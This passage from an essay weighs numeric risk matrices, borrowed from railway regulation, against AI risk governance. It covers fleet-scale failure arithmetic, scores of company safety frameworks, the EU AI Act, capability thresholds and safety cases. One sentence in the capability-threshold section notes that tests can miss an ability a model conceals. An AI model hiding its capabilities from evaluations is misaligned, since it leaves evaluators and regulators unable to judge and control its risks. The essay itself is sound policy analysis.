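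Splitting a scenario into steps makes the guesses easier to inspect, but it does not add data. If an assessor could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction on each of three steps, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The errors may partly cancel, or they may all be in the same direction if the same person made all the guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart and that their results may not be fully reproducible, and they aim for the right order of magnitude. Even that is optimistic for a step that depends on whether someone will choose to attack, because intentions have no rate that an assessor could check.

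### A billion users at six minutes a day

Suppose that a billion people each use a model for six minutes a day, which is 36.5 billion hours a year in total. If the model met the railway's strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of use, it would still have about 37 such failures a year.

The result depends entirely on what the hour belongs to:

| 10⁻⁹ per | Expected events |
|---|---|
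| Hour of operation, with the model as one system | One in 114,000 years |
| Hour of use | 37 a year |
| Conversation, at one per user per day | 365 a year |

All three lines describe the same model with the same number in its documentation. To limit events to one per century across all users, the limit would have to be 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ per hour of use, which is too low for anyone to test.

Small harms are affected just as much. Under the railway matrix, a light injury is tolerable once in a million hours. If bad medical advice from the model hurt users at that rate, it would cause 36,500 light injuries a year, which carry the same weight as 365 deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term *accrual* for small harms that add up through mass use. They also warn of *correlation*, where many hospitals rely on similar models and all misdiagnose the same group of patients. The 37 failures could therefore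 all come in the same week, after an update, rather than one every ten days.

As with any growing fleet, it seems better to start from a limit on total harm per year, which is closer to what the Delphi study and Wisakanto's team measure. Totals and hourly rates are easy to confuse, though. A 10% chance of a catastrophe in five years is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for the whole world. A railway with 10,000 switches, each exactly at its limit, would have dangerous wrong reports four times as often, but the catastrophe would still be the greater danger.

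### Who sets the limit?

The German matrix gets its authority from a number in European law, but AI developers mostly write their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating what risk it will accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" without giving any condition that an outsider could measure.

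The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists the acceptable balance of risks and benefits among the matters its members are still working on, and adds that settling it requires public debate.

Europe's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose AI poses "systemic" risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, the third draft of the Code had separate requirements for analysing systemic risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reporting on each model's safety and security. These steps resemble those in the railway regulation, but the railway regulation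 also specifies the rate that a technical system has to meet.

California requires large developers to publish such frameworks and can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own. The fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to keep them vague.

The exact limit of tolerable risk may not matter much for the largest risks. Saeri and colleagues write that many systems of risk governance would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable, and it is hard to imagine one that would accept a 10% chance of a million deaths. The dispute is over whether the 10% estimate is right. A precise limit matters more for moderate risks, because a company could plausibly argue that they fall on either side of it.

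### What defenders of these matrices want from them

People who build matrices for AI know that their numbers are rough. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. In their view, today's tests measure narrow abilities well but not wider effects on society, and waiting for data on catastrophes means acting too late. They want developers, regulators and insurers to share a vocabulary for comparing systems, or versions of the same system. They also want fixed risk levels at which a company must add safeguards or stop a deployment.

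*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online essay, cites nuclear power as a precedent. When American regulators planned their first large study of reactor accidents, one adviser wondered whether they should dare to begin before they knew how. Critics attacked the 1975 report, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. The essay argues that the numbers were still useful because reviewers could see the assumptions and challenge each one. This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but it supports publishing probabilities and chains of events more than sorting them into ten levels afterwards, because the sorting hides some of the information reviewers need.

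Wanting a common vocabulary is also reasonable, but people do not have one yet, since "catastrophic" starts at one death for Khlaaf and at a million deaths in the Delphi study.

Saeri and colleagues mainly want to help with triage, because nobody has the money to deal with 24 risks at once. Their results can support a rough sorting but not a ranking near the top, where the 95% intervals overlap. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for competition between developers, in fourth place, runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which risks are cheap to reduce, and a moderate risk with an easy remedy may deserve the money first.

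### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Many developers' policies instead use *capability thresholds*, which Stelling and colleagues describe as "if-then" rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, for instance in helping to make a biological weapon, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the company cannot achieve that, it should pause. Supporters value such rules because the company commits itself before it has a finished model and a reason to release it.

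The rules resemble the German security levels, which grade the attacker rather than predict attacks. A laboratory can test what a model is able to do, but not how many people will try to misuse it next year. Likelihood still matters, because somebody must decide how much ability is too much. Stelling and colleagues insist that a company should derive this limit from the risk it is prepared to accept, by modelling how the harm would occur. A company that sets a threshold without doing this still accepts some level of risk, but does not state it. Tests can also miss an ability, particularly if the model conceals it. The rules cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown ones.

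A *safety case* requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, such an argument for an advanced model usually claims that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Wisakanto and colleagues consider safety cases compatible with their own method, which assesses how risky a system is rather than explaining why it is safe, and each method can use the other's evidence. Khlaaf also wants safety cases used alongside the hazard risk index.

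Railways already combine the two, because the supplier has to demonstrate that the equipment meets the rate from the matrix. An AI developer can write such a demonstration, but without an agreed limit it is unclear what it has to show. The missing limit matters least for the claim of inability. If thorough tests show that a model cannot help with an essential step in making a pathogen, people cannot use it to cause harm that way, and nobody has to estimate how many would have tried. The claim no longer holds once a more capable model can help with that step.
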